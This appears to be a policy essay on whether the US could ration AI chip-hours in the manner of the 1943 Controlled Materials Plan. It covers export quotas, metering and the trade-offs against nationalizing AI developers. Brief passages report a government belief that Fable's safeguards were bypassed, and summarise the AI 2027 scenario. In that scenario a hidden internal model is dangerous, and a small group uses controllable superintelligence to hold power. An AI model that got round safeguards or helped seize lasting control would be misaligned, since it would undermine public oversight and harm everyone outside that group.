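Both programs are small compared with private industry. Frontier and Aurora together have about 100,000 graphics processors, so INCITE's 60 percent equals about 60,000 of them running all year, before maintenance downtime. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, nearly all of them faster than the processors in Frontier and Aurora.

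The Resource has about $30 million in funding, whereas the largest cloud companies planned to invest roughly $690 billion in 2026, about 23,000 times as much. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Resource, which also receives donated computing time, and the companies' figure includes buildings and power equipment as well as chips. But even if the Resource's funding increased a hundredfold, it would equal less than 0.5% of the companies' planned investment.

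INCITE would be a useful model for the paperwork of a chip ration but a poor way to control AI developers, because an award adds to the computing time a researcher can use and doesn't limit what anyone buys elsewhere. A company whose application is rejected can rent time from a commercial cloud the same day, whereas a wartime shipyard without an allotment had no comparable alternative. INCITE is also of little help in judging how a government could allocate time on computers it doesn't own, since the program divides time on machines at the government's own laboratories.

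### Caps for whole countries

Export law gives the US government a more direct way to limit quantities. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license to sell a product abroad and can refuse to grant one. The department does not have to make the findings that the Defense Production Act requires for control of the civilian market, but its power covers only exports and the later movement of the goods overseas.

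In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the department used this power to set quotas for much of the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025) described the plan, which became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Buyers in a group of close allies could import AI chips without a license. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China, would generally be refused. For every other country, the bureau would by default approve licenses until sales reached that country's cap and refuse them afterwards.

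The bureau set the cap in computing power so that buyers could not get around it by ordering fewer but faster chips. Its measure, total processing performance, multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 16,000 points. According to *The Parting Blow*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, each capped country could import 790 million points between 2025 and 2027, enough for just under 50,000 H100s.

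The cap was the same for every country, whatever its size or plans. A claimant agency in 1943 had to show what it would build with its steel, but India did not have to justify its 790 million points and could not get a larger share of a common supply by making a good case. The bureau also set no chips aside for India, so if Indian firms bought half the permitted amount, the bureau had no unused chips to give to Brazil.

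Large companies could get a separate allowance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* states that once a company won approval as a trusted operator of data centers, its chips no longer counted against the host country's cap. The most trusted operators, based in the United States or an allied country, had limits on where they could put their chips. An American cloud company with a million chips of equal power would have had to keep at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries, including at least 500,000 in the United States, and could have installed no more than 70,000 in any other single country. Within those limits, the company chose the locations, much as a wartime prime contractor divided its own metal.

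Small orders were also exempt. Under the rule's text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a single recipient could import up to 26.9 million points a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without counting against its country's cap. The wartime plan had a similar exception but rationed the warehouses that filled such orders, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule set no limit on their total. Thirty unrelated buyers using the full exception could have imported as much in one year as their country's cap allowed in three years.

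It is unknown how well the caps would have worked, because the government dropped them before they could be tested. Most of the requirements were due to apply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Trump administration told enforcement officials to ignore them and promised a formal repeal and a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The bureau did not send a follow-up rule to the White House budget office for review until February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). It had earlier published plans to rescind portions of the old rule and adopt a more streamlined system.

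### American buyers first

A quantity limit now applies to some chip sales to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on January 15, 2026, covers Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. The bureau previously presumed that it should deny licenses to export these chips to China. It now considers each application individually if the exporter certifies that it meets a list of conditions.

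Total sales of a chip to China and Macau cannot exceed half of what the exporter has shipped in total to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American customers, it could apply to sell up to 300,000 to Chinese ones. The limit rises with American sales, so it stops rising once American customers switch to a newer model. This keeps China's supply of each chip below America's, but officials do not decide how many chips either country needs.

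The exporter must also certify that the sales will not delay any American order for its advanced chips, and that it will not divert foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users. The first condition works like a priority rating that puts every American buyer ahead of every Chinese one, but it does not rank American buyers against each other. The second covers factories in Taiwan. A rated order could not bind them, but the bureau can make the foundry's behavior a condition of the license.

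These promises would be hard to check during a worldwide chip shortage. Almost any H200 uses factory time or memory that could have gone into another chip, and whether an American customer would have bought that other chip is a matter of judgment. The bureau gets supporting data from the exporter and says it will routinely confirm the certifications. But it does not compare all claims with the expected supply, as planners did during the war.

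A sale of H200s to China might have needed permission from both the US and Chinese governments, because Chinese authorities were drafting their own rules on purchases of the chip, according to Nikkei Asia. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on December 4 that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China, so the quota matters little for the moment. Nobody else receives the unused quota, though Nvidia is free to sell the chips elsewhere.

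In 2025 Congress considered a broader domestic priority, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, according to Faisal, and Congress removed it from that year's defense bill. The January 2026 rule applies a similar idea through licensing, though only to chips in the H200's class or below.

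The bills that lawmakers want to attach to this year's defense bill rely on bans and tracking. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell models for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licenses for other advanced chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for AI chips shipped abroad. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

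None of these bills, as Faisal describes them, would divide chips among American users. But any ration needs a way to know where the chips are, and the tracking requirement would supply one. Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, acknowledged to senators on December 3 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia will also require some cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can track its processors for government audits.

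Counting chips is not enough if a company can use them from another country. A Commerce Department rule issued in November requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Officials have begun to control who uses a cluster as well as who buys its chips.

### How close these come to an allotment

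None of the current practices gives a named firm a fixed quantity for a stated period while barring it from getting more elsewhere, as a wartime allotment did:

| Practice | Who decides | Unit | Test | Unused share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's capacity | Central and local officials | Probably wafers | Unpublished, but Huawei comes first | Unknown |
| INCITE | Program managers, after review | Node-hours in a year | Scientific value and ability to use the machine | Centers can reassign it |
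| Diffusion Rule caps (never enforced) | Commerce Department | Processing performance, 2025 to 2027 | The buyer's country | No chips set aside |
| H200 sales to China | Commerce Department | Share of sales in the United States | Exporter's certifications and case-by-case review | No chips set aside |

China's practice is the closest in substance to the Controlled Materials Plan. Officials there are dividing a scarce industrial input among competing companies, most of which cannot easily get it elsewhere. If Nikkei Asia's sources are right that officials influence how much each company receives, they are doing roughly what the Requirements Committee did. But a chip designer apparently has no published quantity to plan around and no formal way to claim more. And because SMIC is partly state-owned, it is hard to know whether the same instructions would work on a fully private foundry.

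INCITE is closer in form to the Controlled Materials Plan because it allocates fixed quantities of computing time for stated periods and has rules for taking time back. The export quotas show that officials can set limits for private companies in units of computing power. But a company that reaches an export limit can still sell unlimited chips at home, and American developers can buy them without permission.

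Even in China, the known rationing goes no further than the companies that design chips. Huawei may get more of SMIC's wafers than Cambricon does, but there is no public evidence that officials decide how many chip-hours DeepSeek can use to train its next model.

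## A controlled materials plan for AI computing, worked through

A government would have to go further than any of these practices to decide how many chip-hours each AI developer could use. The Controlled Materials Plan offers a method because its allocations extended to individual firms. The War Production Board built it for metals that were already scarce, and AI computing is also scarce.

### The shortage in late 2026

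In 2024 and 2025, AI companies most often ran short of electric power for their data centers. By the spring of 2026, chip production was the tightest limit, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS. TSMC, which makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, could not process enough wafers. It was using about 70 percent of its 3-nanometer capacity in early 2025, but by the end of that year it was running those lines at or above their planned limit, partly by putting off maintenance. TSMC reportedly refused requests for more capacity from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips.

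High-bandwidth memory was the other main shortage. A gigabyte of it takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and only three large companies make memory chips. New factories for either product take years to build. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as they age, but CNAS found that an hour on an H100 cost more in 2026 than it had several years earlier.

The shortage lasted through the autumn. In September, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's most advanced processes and the packaging that joins processors to memory were still in short supply. In April, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, had expected supply to catch up with demand in 2027. *TSMC Sees No Sign of Slowing Chip Demand* (Park, 2026) reported that by October the company expected 2027 to be tighter than 2026. But Wei said he could not tell whether the gap would widen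 or narrow, according to *TSMC's Quarterly Net Profit Hits a Record* (Zheng, 2026).

AI computing is also limited by how quickly customers can install chips. *Broadcom Q3 Results* (Millward, 2026) reported that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that his company could ship "significantly more" but doubted that customers would install the chips on time, partly because of a lack of data center sites. A developer with an allotment of new chips but no site for them would be in the same position as the Navy with steel hulls but no valves.

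TSMC already rations its capacity by its own rules. It reserves some for long-standing customers such as Apple, even at lower prices. According to Park, it checks whether demand is real by reviewing cloud companies' finances, construction plans and power supply, and it has sent a team to the United States to look at data centers and electricity. Price also limits demand, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a possible rise in the price of packaging. But long contracts cover much of the industry's capacity, so a latecomer may be unable to buy more at any price. A government plan would therefore override at least part of an existing private rationing system.

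### Quotas, reserves and allotments

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, treat allocation as one of the main ways a government can steer AI. The government would change which people and projects get computing power, to speed up some uses of AI and slow down others. Computing power suits this better than data or algorithms do, because two users can't have the same hour on the same chip, even though both can copy the same algorithm. Officials can also count chips, and few companies make them.

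Public supercomputers are their main existing example, but they also consider two ways of restricting supply. Under a compute quota, the law would limit how many AI chips manufacturers could make each year. This would slow the whole field and raise prices, but officials would not control who got the chips. Under a compute reserve, the government would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, perhaps using priority orders under the Defense Production Act, and then resell them or rent out time on them. The government might fill half of every order and hold back the rest until a review six months later. Officials could then choose who got chips, but they would need a lot of money up front, and the chips in the reserve would lose value as better ones came out.

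Sastry and colleagues endorse neither idea. They note that societies rarely give officials the power to set the pace of a whole technical field, and they leave open whether doing so would be wise here.

Like a reserve, an allotment plan would let officials choose who gets computing, but the government would not have to buy the chips. The hypothetical design below is based on the War Production Board's rules, and Sastry and colleagues did not propose it.

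### The plan part by part

| Wartime part | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
| Controlled materials | New AI chips, and chip-hours on installed ones |
| Mills | Cloud companies for chip-hours, and chip designers such as Nvidia for new chips |
| Claimant agencies | The departments of Defense, Energy and Health for their own programs, and Commerce for everyone else |
| Requirements Committee | A committee of these agencies, whose chairman decides |
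| Prime consumers | AI developers |
| Secondary consumers | Firms that work for a developer, such as outside testers |
| Bill of materials | The chip-hours needed to train a model or serve a number of users |
| Allotment number | A code that the developer gives to its cloud company |
| Production directive | An order telling a cloud company which chips to offer, and in what size of cluster |
| Class B procedure | Direct applications from universities, hospitals and small firms |

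If the Energy Department wanted a model for designing reactors, it would ask a developer how many chip-hours the work would take and include them in its quarterly claim. The committee would set the department's total, and the department would give the developer a share. The developer would then give its code to a cloud company, which would count the hours and stop the work when they ran out.

The War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) also provided for "designated" allotments, which came with specific directions. Under a plan for AI computing, an agency could use one to give a developer computing hours for running an existing model but not for training a new one.

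The agencies' role is the part of the plan that carries over least well to AI. In 1943 the agencies were the customers for most of what factories made from the metal, which gave them a reason to question a contractor's figures. AI developers sell mainly to businesses and the public, so Commerce would be the claimant for most of the country's chip-hours and would have to choose directly among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their rivals. Because it would not have ordered anything from them, it would have no contract to check their requests against and little to lose if they overstated their needs.

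The cloud companies are also an awkward substitute for the mills, because several of them compete with their customers. Google, Amazon and Meta own large amounts of computing, and Sastry and colleagues note that most other leading developers have partnerships with one of the big cloud companies. A cloud company would have to fill a rival's allotment from machines that its own researchers wanted. Bethlehem Steel had a similar double role during the war, since it both made plate and built ships. But in AI, companies with this conflict control much of the supply. The plan would have to give Google an allotment to use its own chips or leave out one of the largest developers.

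### One quarter in chip-hours

Suppose a country has a million identical AI chips, each available 90 percent of the time. Over a 13-week quarter, or 2,184 hours, they supply about 1.97 billion chip-hours. The table divides this supply in the same proportions as carbon steel in the fourth quarter of 1943, using figures from Landon-Lane and Rockoff. The table is an illustration, not a forecast.

| Step | Share of supply | Chip-hours (billions) |
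|---|---|---|
| Supply | 100% | 1.97 |
| Agencies request | 127% | 2.51 |
| Committee allots | 109% | 2.13 |
| Agencies pass on | 103% | 2.03 |

If the cuts fell evenly, a developer that asked for 400 million chip-hours would get about 324 million. Developers would still hold claims to about 66 million more hours than the chips could supply, which is the output of about 33,000 chips for a quarter. In 1943, a mill with too many orders could ship the last of them a few weeks late. A cloud company could also make some users wait, but it would need rules for deciding whose work to delay.

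The steel proportions may understate the shortage of chips. In November 2025 Wei said that demand for TSMC's advanced capacity was about three times what the company could produce. If agencies asked for three times the supply of chip-hours, the committee would have to refuse two thirds of what they requested. An even cut would make little sense, because many projects would be useless at a third of their size, so officials would have to reject whole programs.

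### A bill of materials for a model

A developer might plan a training run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which Biden's 2023 order required companies to report a run. On H100s working at their full 2,000 trillion operations a second, the run would take 139 million chip-hours. But chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for each other. If they average 40 percent of their top speed, the developer needs 347 million chip-hours, almost 18 percent of the illustrative supply. The lost time corresponds to the metal that the Board's imaginary Victory Corporation cut away when it made gun tubes.

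On 100,000 chips, this run would last nearly two quarters. The developer would use about 197 million chip-hours in the first quarter and need another 151 million in the second. The wartime rule on advance promises would just barely cover that need, since 80 percent of 197 million is 157 million.

Officials could check this arithmetic and compare developers' efficiency, but they would have more trouble judging the figure of 10²⁷ for the size of the training run. In the earlier example, a truck took about 2 tons of steel, and the Army would have gained nothing from using 3. A model usually gets better with more computing, so a developer can productively use almost any amount. The size of a training run is therefore a decision about what to build, like the choice between a destroyer and an escort ship. In dividing chip-hours among developers, the committee would also be deciding, in effect,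 how capable their models should be.

Other work is harder to list on a bill of materials. Researchers run experiments because they do not know the results, and each result determines what they try next. The hours needed to serve customers depend on how many people use a model, which may change within weeks. Sastry and colleagues thought in 2024 that most AI computing already went to running models, so forecasts of customer demand would make up a large part of the claims.

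### Chips last for years

A developer that stops receiving new chips can keep using the ones it has, whereas a shipyard that stopped receiving steel soon had to stop work because it had already built its old steel into ships. A developer with 300,000 chips would still have about 590 million chip-hours every quarter.

Controlling only new chips would therefore work slowly. If the country starts with a million chips and adds 100,000 a quarter, officials will have allotted 9 percent of the chips after one quarter and 29 percent after a year. Companies would also have a reason to keep old equipment longer. According to CNAS, Meta has already said it will extend the planned life of some older data centers because it cannot buy enough new servers.

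Allocating chip-hours on installed chips would give officials control at once. But they would be telling companies how to use machines the companies had already bought, which would probably meet more resistance in court and in Congress than a limit on new purchases. The Board's rules on metal stocks are a partial precedent, since they barred a firm from buying more until it had used up its surplus.

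An allotment of new chips would also outlast the quarter in which officials made it. If the committee favored one developer for a year and then changed its mind, the developer would keep the chips. To correct the mistake, the government would need a right to reassign them or would have to favor other developers later.

### An unused hour is gone

Reserves of computing time would be wasteful because unused hours are lost. Agencies in 1943 kept some metal back for emergencies, and the country lost little as long as somebody used it later. Holding back 5 percent of the illustrative supply would waste 98 million chip-hours, equivalent to switching off 50,000 chips for the quarter. Agencies could avoid most of that waste by lending the reserved hours to users who agreed to stop at short notice. This would suit a batch of small experiments better than a service with millions of customers.

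The plan would also need a much faster way to reassign computing. Under the wartime timetable, the committee divided the metal two months before the quarter began. A developer might abandon a training run in its first week, and most of its hours would go unused if officials waited for the next quarterly meeting to reassign them. The simplest remedy is to let developers sell or lend unused hours to each other. But officials would then lose control over who got the hours, and a developer could profit by asking for more than it needed.

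### Hours are not equal

A ton of steel plate was much the same whichever mill made it, but an hour on a new AI chip can be worth several hours on an old one. If two developers each received 100 million chip-hours and one had chips that ran twice as fast, that developer would get twice as much computing.

Officials could convert everything into H100-equivalents, as Epoch AI does for production, but a single measure would not suit every use. According to CNAS, the performance of a finished model depends heavily on how quickly the chip moves data through its memory. Two chips with the same arithmetic speed might therefore be equally good for training but very different for answering users' questions.

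The location of the hours also matters, because a large training run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them. A developer could not replace a cluster of 100,000 chips with the same number spread across 50 data centers. The Board set each mill's output of plate and wire separately, and a computing plan could similarly divide hours into a few categories, such as new chips in large clusters, new chips in small ones, and older chips. Each extra category would make the allotments more useful but would also leave more hours unused because they were in the wrong category.

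### The leading foundry is in Taiwan

The U.S. government cannot give orders to TSMC's factories in Taiwan the way the Board could to the mills. TSMC's first Arizona factory makes 4-nanometer chips, but Nvidia's newest AI chips need the 3-nanometer process. The second Arizona factory should start production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Zhang's *TSMC Earnings Call*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. However, TSMC plans to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six elsewhere, Zheng reports. Two of the three big memory makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are South Korean.

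Washington could instead give orders to the American companies that design the chips, which have some control over what the foundry makes for them. When sales of the H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved its capacity at TSMC to a newer model that American customers had ordered. Officials could direct a change like that and tell Nvidia which developers to supply. But they could not make TSMC give Nvidia more wafers, and if they made Nvidia's business too difficult, TSMC could give Nvidia's capacity to a designer in another country.

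The committee would also know less about its own supply than its predecessor did. In 1943 the officials who estimated the steel supply also set the mills' production. An American estimate of next year's chip supply would depend on decisions made in Taiwan and South Korea, and on whether the factories there kept running.

A ration of chip-hours avoids part of this problem because it applies to chips already in American data centers. But American companies build many data centers abroad, and a developer with a small allotment could rent time in one of them unless the rules covered all the chip-hours it used worldwide.

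### Padding, hoarding and the cloud company's meter

During the chip shortage that followed the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, customers ordered the same chips twice to be sure of getting enough, according to CNAS. Manufacturers expanded to meet the orders and were left with excess capacity. Allotments would prevent double orders, since a developer could not order more than its share, but would encourage developers to exaggerate their needs. In the training example, a developer could raise its stated need from 347 million chip-hours to 463 million by assuming that its chips would average 30 percent of their top speed instead of 40. Officials could check for this by comparing the assumed percentage with the one from the developer's last run.

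A developer could hoard new chips in a warehouse, like steel, and inspectors could find them, especially with the registry of chip sales and transfers that Sastry and colleagues discuss. Hoarding chip-hours would look different from wartime hoarding because nobody can store them. A developer that feared losing its unused hours would keep its chips busy with experiments of little value, and its records would show that it had used its full allotment.

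Cloud companies could give officials much better information than the Board had. They often bill by the chip-hour, so they already count what each customer uses. The Board received reports on metal stocks only after the end of each quarter, whereas a cloud company could report every day. A mill could not track its steel after shipping it, but a cloud company keeps the chips and can shut off a customer that exceeds its limit.

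Officials can also learn something about the type of work from the meter. Serving customers produces constant internet traffic, while a training run mostly reads data stored nearby, so Sastry and colleagues think that a data center operator could often tell them apart. Telling a medical model from a military one would be much harder, because a chip receives only long sequences of very simple instructions. Officials who wanted to know more would have to look at the users' data and code, which would seriously compromise privacy and trade secrets. Researchers are working on ways for developers to prove what they ran without revealing everything, but in 2024 Sastry and colleagues described many of these methods as still at an early stage.

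Metering is least reliable when a developer owns its chips, because the developer reports its own hours of use. A company racing its competitors would have a stronger motive to keep two sets of books than the wartime aircraft office had, so officials would need their own inspectors or tamper-resistant records from the chips.

Collecting the claims would be dangerous, because together they would show what every leading developer planned to train, when and on how many chips. Sastry and colleagues warn that even ordinary reports on computing use would attract foreign and commercial spies, and that employees who moved between the regulator and competing companies could carry secrets.

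But the plan would need some of those employees. Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that Eberstadt's own files on the Controlled Materials Plan deal almost entirely with staffing. People who understood materials control and would move to Washington full time were very hard to find, which may be one reason the plan was not fully running until mid-1943. Many of the people who could judge whether a training run needs 347 million chip-hours are employed by the companies that would be requesting those hours.

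## Allocation compared with nationalization of AI developers

An allotment plan for AI computing would be hard to staff, and its records would attract spies, so it would be worth the trouble only if it could do much of what people want from nationalization. They want at least six things: military access to the best models, protection of model weights, safety rules, control over the pace of development, public control of a dangerous power, and a share of the profits. A government could control the pace fairly well by dividing chip-hours, but it would also need contracts, laws or taxes for most of the other aims.

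### Owners, regulators and skeptics

In 2026, public ownership of AI companies gained supporters who agree on little else. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. Three days later, Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, as Lichtenberg reported in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026).

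Schneier and Nathan Sanders (not the senator) go further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), but only if the companies fail financially. They would turn the research teams into national laboratories under Congress and run the data centers like public water or power utilities. The companies have not failed, and Anthropic's valuation was around $965 billion when it filed confidentially on June 1 to sell shares to the public, according to Latitude Media's *A government stake in AI means taking on the industry's power problem*.

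Others want a single national program, which does not have to mean public ownership. The Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* points out that private companies worked on the atomic bomb and the moon landings, but that the government planned and scheduled both projects.

In 2024, writers on AI policy began to describe a more gradual course as "soft nationalization." They thought a full takeover unlikely because the companies were enormous and several leading labs were closely tied to the rest of a parent company's business. They expected the government to add controls one at a time, such as reports on training, security clearances for researchers, caps on computing and seats on company boards. The term is loose, since many industries file reports and admit inspectors but are not called nationalized.

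The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* made a similar forecast in 2026 and argued that soft nationalization had already begun. It predicted that the government would first demand information, then require permission for some training and releases, and then draw the companies into defense work. Government allocation of computing capacity belongs to the third step, just before outright nationalization, which the article predicted only in a crisis.

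Some critics object to state control by any of these routes. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave the United States with a Chinese-style system of social control. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* classes both nationalization and global bans on development as extreme proposals. Data & Society (2026), a research institute, also dislikes the president's deals with companies but wants to redirect the state's power over AI rather than reduce it.

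### Military access

The government already has a good deal of access to AI developers' models. The Cairo Review reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks, and that Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency. That same year, the Pentagon and Anthropic were fighting over the terms of use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, a dispute that more chip-hours would not have settled.

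An allotment could reserve computing so that military users never had to wait behind commercial customers, though an ordinary rated order could usually do the same. Neither measure would give the armed forces a model that its developer refused to supply on the military's terms.

If a developer refuses the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon's best remedy is to buy from another. Rozenshtein notes that Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted those terms for classified work by February. This remedy works as long as several developers have models of similar quality. If one company had a much better model and refused, the government would have a stronger reason to want ownership, or a law specifying what the company had to provide.

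### Protecting model weights

Limiting a developer's computing does not help prevent the theft of its models, because copying a model's weights takes very little computing. A thief who copied the model from the earlier example would avoid the 347 million chip-hours needed to train it.

In its 2025 advice to the White House, the think tank IFP said that companies spend too little on security because they are racing each other, and one that paid for defenses against the best Chinese hackers could fall behind. IFP proposed special zones for very large data centers, where the government would speed up permits and use the Defense Production Act to get turbines and transformers delivered sooner. In return, companies would have to meet strict security requirements.

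Allotments could support the same kind of trade. If the committee gave out chip-hours only in data centers that had passed a security inspection, a developer could no longer gain on its rivals by neglecting security. But officials would still have to write the standards and find the inspectors. IFP thinks existing federal standards are not enough to protect against the most capable attackers, and wants the government to help directly with screening staff and testing defenses.

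A government that owned the developer could order all this without bargaining, but it would have to do the same security work. No owner can protect weights that a company has already published. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) says that the developer has lost control of the weights by then, and that export controls help only if officials apply them at the right points.

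### Safety rules and the release controls of 2026

In June 2026 the government showed how much it could control AI companies without owning them or rationing their chips. On June 2 Trump signed an order that invited developers to let officials test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order stated explicitly that it did not create a licensing requirement.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The government apparently believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Public reports suggest that Amazon's cloud business had alerted officials. Anthropic said the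 problem was limited. Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns. The government lifted the controls on July 1, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

Without waiting for a similar letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, saying that the government had asked it to start this way. The administration cleared a broad release in early July. The left-leaning Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the whole arrangement is voluntary "in name only." The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation had already described the June order in much the same way in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

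These controls worked faster than rationing new chips could. The Commerce Department ended public access to two models with one letter. In the earlier example, officials who controlled only new chips would have allotted 29 percent of the country's chip stock after a year.

But the controls were also crude. An order aimed at foreigners cut off Americans too, and comparable models were still available elsewhere. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that companies had to negotiate with several agencies that sometimes disagreed. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the administration had still not published its testing framework in October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

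Release controls also don't cover models that a company uses only internally. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, follows a fictional American developer called OpenBrain. The company uses its most dangerous model internally to do research and manage cybersecurity, and the public learns of it only from a leak. Officials who controlled OpenBrain's chip-hours could have denied that model computing time before its release, but they would also have needed reporting and testing rules to learn that it existed and was dangerous.

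### Slowing development, or concentrating it

Allotments are best suited to controlling the pace of development, because the committee could give developers fewer chip hours for training new models while leaving them enough to serve their customers. Schneier and Sanders want public ownership partly to end the waste of rival companies training similar models at ever larger scale. The committee could reduce that duplication without nationalizing the companies.

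Allocation could also concentrate computing in one company. In *AI 2027*, the White House fears losing its lead over China and draws up a plan to use the Defense Production Act to take data centers from OpenBrain's American rivals and give them to OpenBrain. The plan would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing from 20 percent to 50 percent. American companies together have 70 percent, so OpenBrain's rivals would lose 30 of their 50 percentage points, or 60 percent of their computing.

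The act would not support this plan as the scenario describes it, because Congress has repealed the power to requisition property. A president could try to allocate time in the rivals' data centers instead, because the act covers services and facilities. The president would have to persuade a court that the national defense required the government to take more than half of several companies' computing for a competitor.

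In one of the scenario's two endings, the government does combine the leading projects to give OpenBrain more computing power. It also brings in outside researchers, who help the company build a superintelligence that people can control. But the superintelligence answers to a small committee of company leaders and officials, who gain power over everyone else and mostly use it well. The scenario's writers say they do not recommend this course, and they warn that such a group could use its AI systems to keep power permanently.

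*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives five criteria for judging plans to slow AI research. A policy should target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm, not slow the spread of existing AI, have little downside if the danger never appears, not penalize cautious developers, and not create an agency that is easy to misuse. A cap on training hours could meet the first two if officials could keep training separate from other work. An agency that decided how much computing every developer received would have trouble meeting the last, particularly if it could give most of the hours to one firm.

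An American ration would also slow only the developers it reached. Chinese companies would keep training, and some of them give their models away.

### Public control

Some people want nationalization because they think no private company should hold so much power. As owner, the state could replace the managers, open the records and decide what the models are for. An allotment committee can limit how much computing the managers have, but it leaves them in charge of the company.

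Government ownership would transfer the power to officials, who could also abuse it. Schneier and Sanders expect Congress to oversee the public laboratories more rigorously than investors have overseen the companies. But by the fall, Congress had not written rules for the release controls the administration was already using. The Center for American Progress wants a law that would let a president temporarily restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Those limits would make it harder for a president to abuse the power, whether or not the government owned the company.

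The government could also build public computing. Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, argues that a president could use the act to buy AI chips for a public cloud and move the government ahead of other buyers. The act's fund can carry over no more than $750 million, and Dodge estimates that the money available would buy thousands of chips. A cloud of that size would help researchers, but it would give the public no control over a company with hundreds of thousands of chips. Dodge also concedes that the purchases could displace important private uses during a shortage.

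### A share of the profits

Allotments would bring in no money unless the government charged for them. It could auction the chip-hours, but then the richest developers would get most of them, and officials would no longer choose the most important uses.

Senator Sanders's bill would put half of each large AI company's stock into a public fund, which would pay dividends and hold votes and board seats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Sanders he supported the principle but not the 50 percent share, according to Euronews' *Public ownership of AI* (2026). Altman had pitched a government stake to officials months earlier.

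A government can also share in a company's profits without controlling it. In August 2025 the US government converted $8.9 billion of grants to Intel into 10 percent of the chipmaker's stock, with no board seats or votes. It paid $20.47 a share, and the price later reached about $120, according to *Wind of change*. A stake in an AI company could do much worse. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI documents that projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

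Shares would also give the government a reason to favor the companies it partly owned. Latitude Media points out that Washington regulates the grid these companies depend on, so it would profit from its own decisions about how fast to connect data centers. The conflict would be worse if the same government also allotted the chips. Quartz notes that foreign customers might also trust American AI less, much as the United States distrusted Huawei. A tax on profits would raise money without most of these problems.

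### The argument for allocation

The case for using allotments instead of nationalization can be set out in five premises:

1. Computing limits progress in AI.
2. The state can rank the uses of computing.
3. The state can enforce its allotments.
4. Whoever controls computing controls the conduct that matters.
5. Allotments cost less than ownership.

If all five are true, a government can get what it wants from nationalization more cheaply by dividing chip-hours.

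It is largely true that computing limits progress on the most advanced models, whose developers are buying every chip they can get. In the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of its best model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, but they speed up research only about 50-fold because they lack computing for experiments. *AI 2027* assumes this limit, so it is not evidence for it. Even with the limit, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of improvements to its methods every week, so a fixed supply of chips would not stop its progress.

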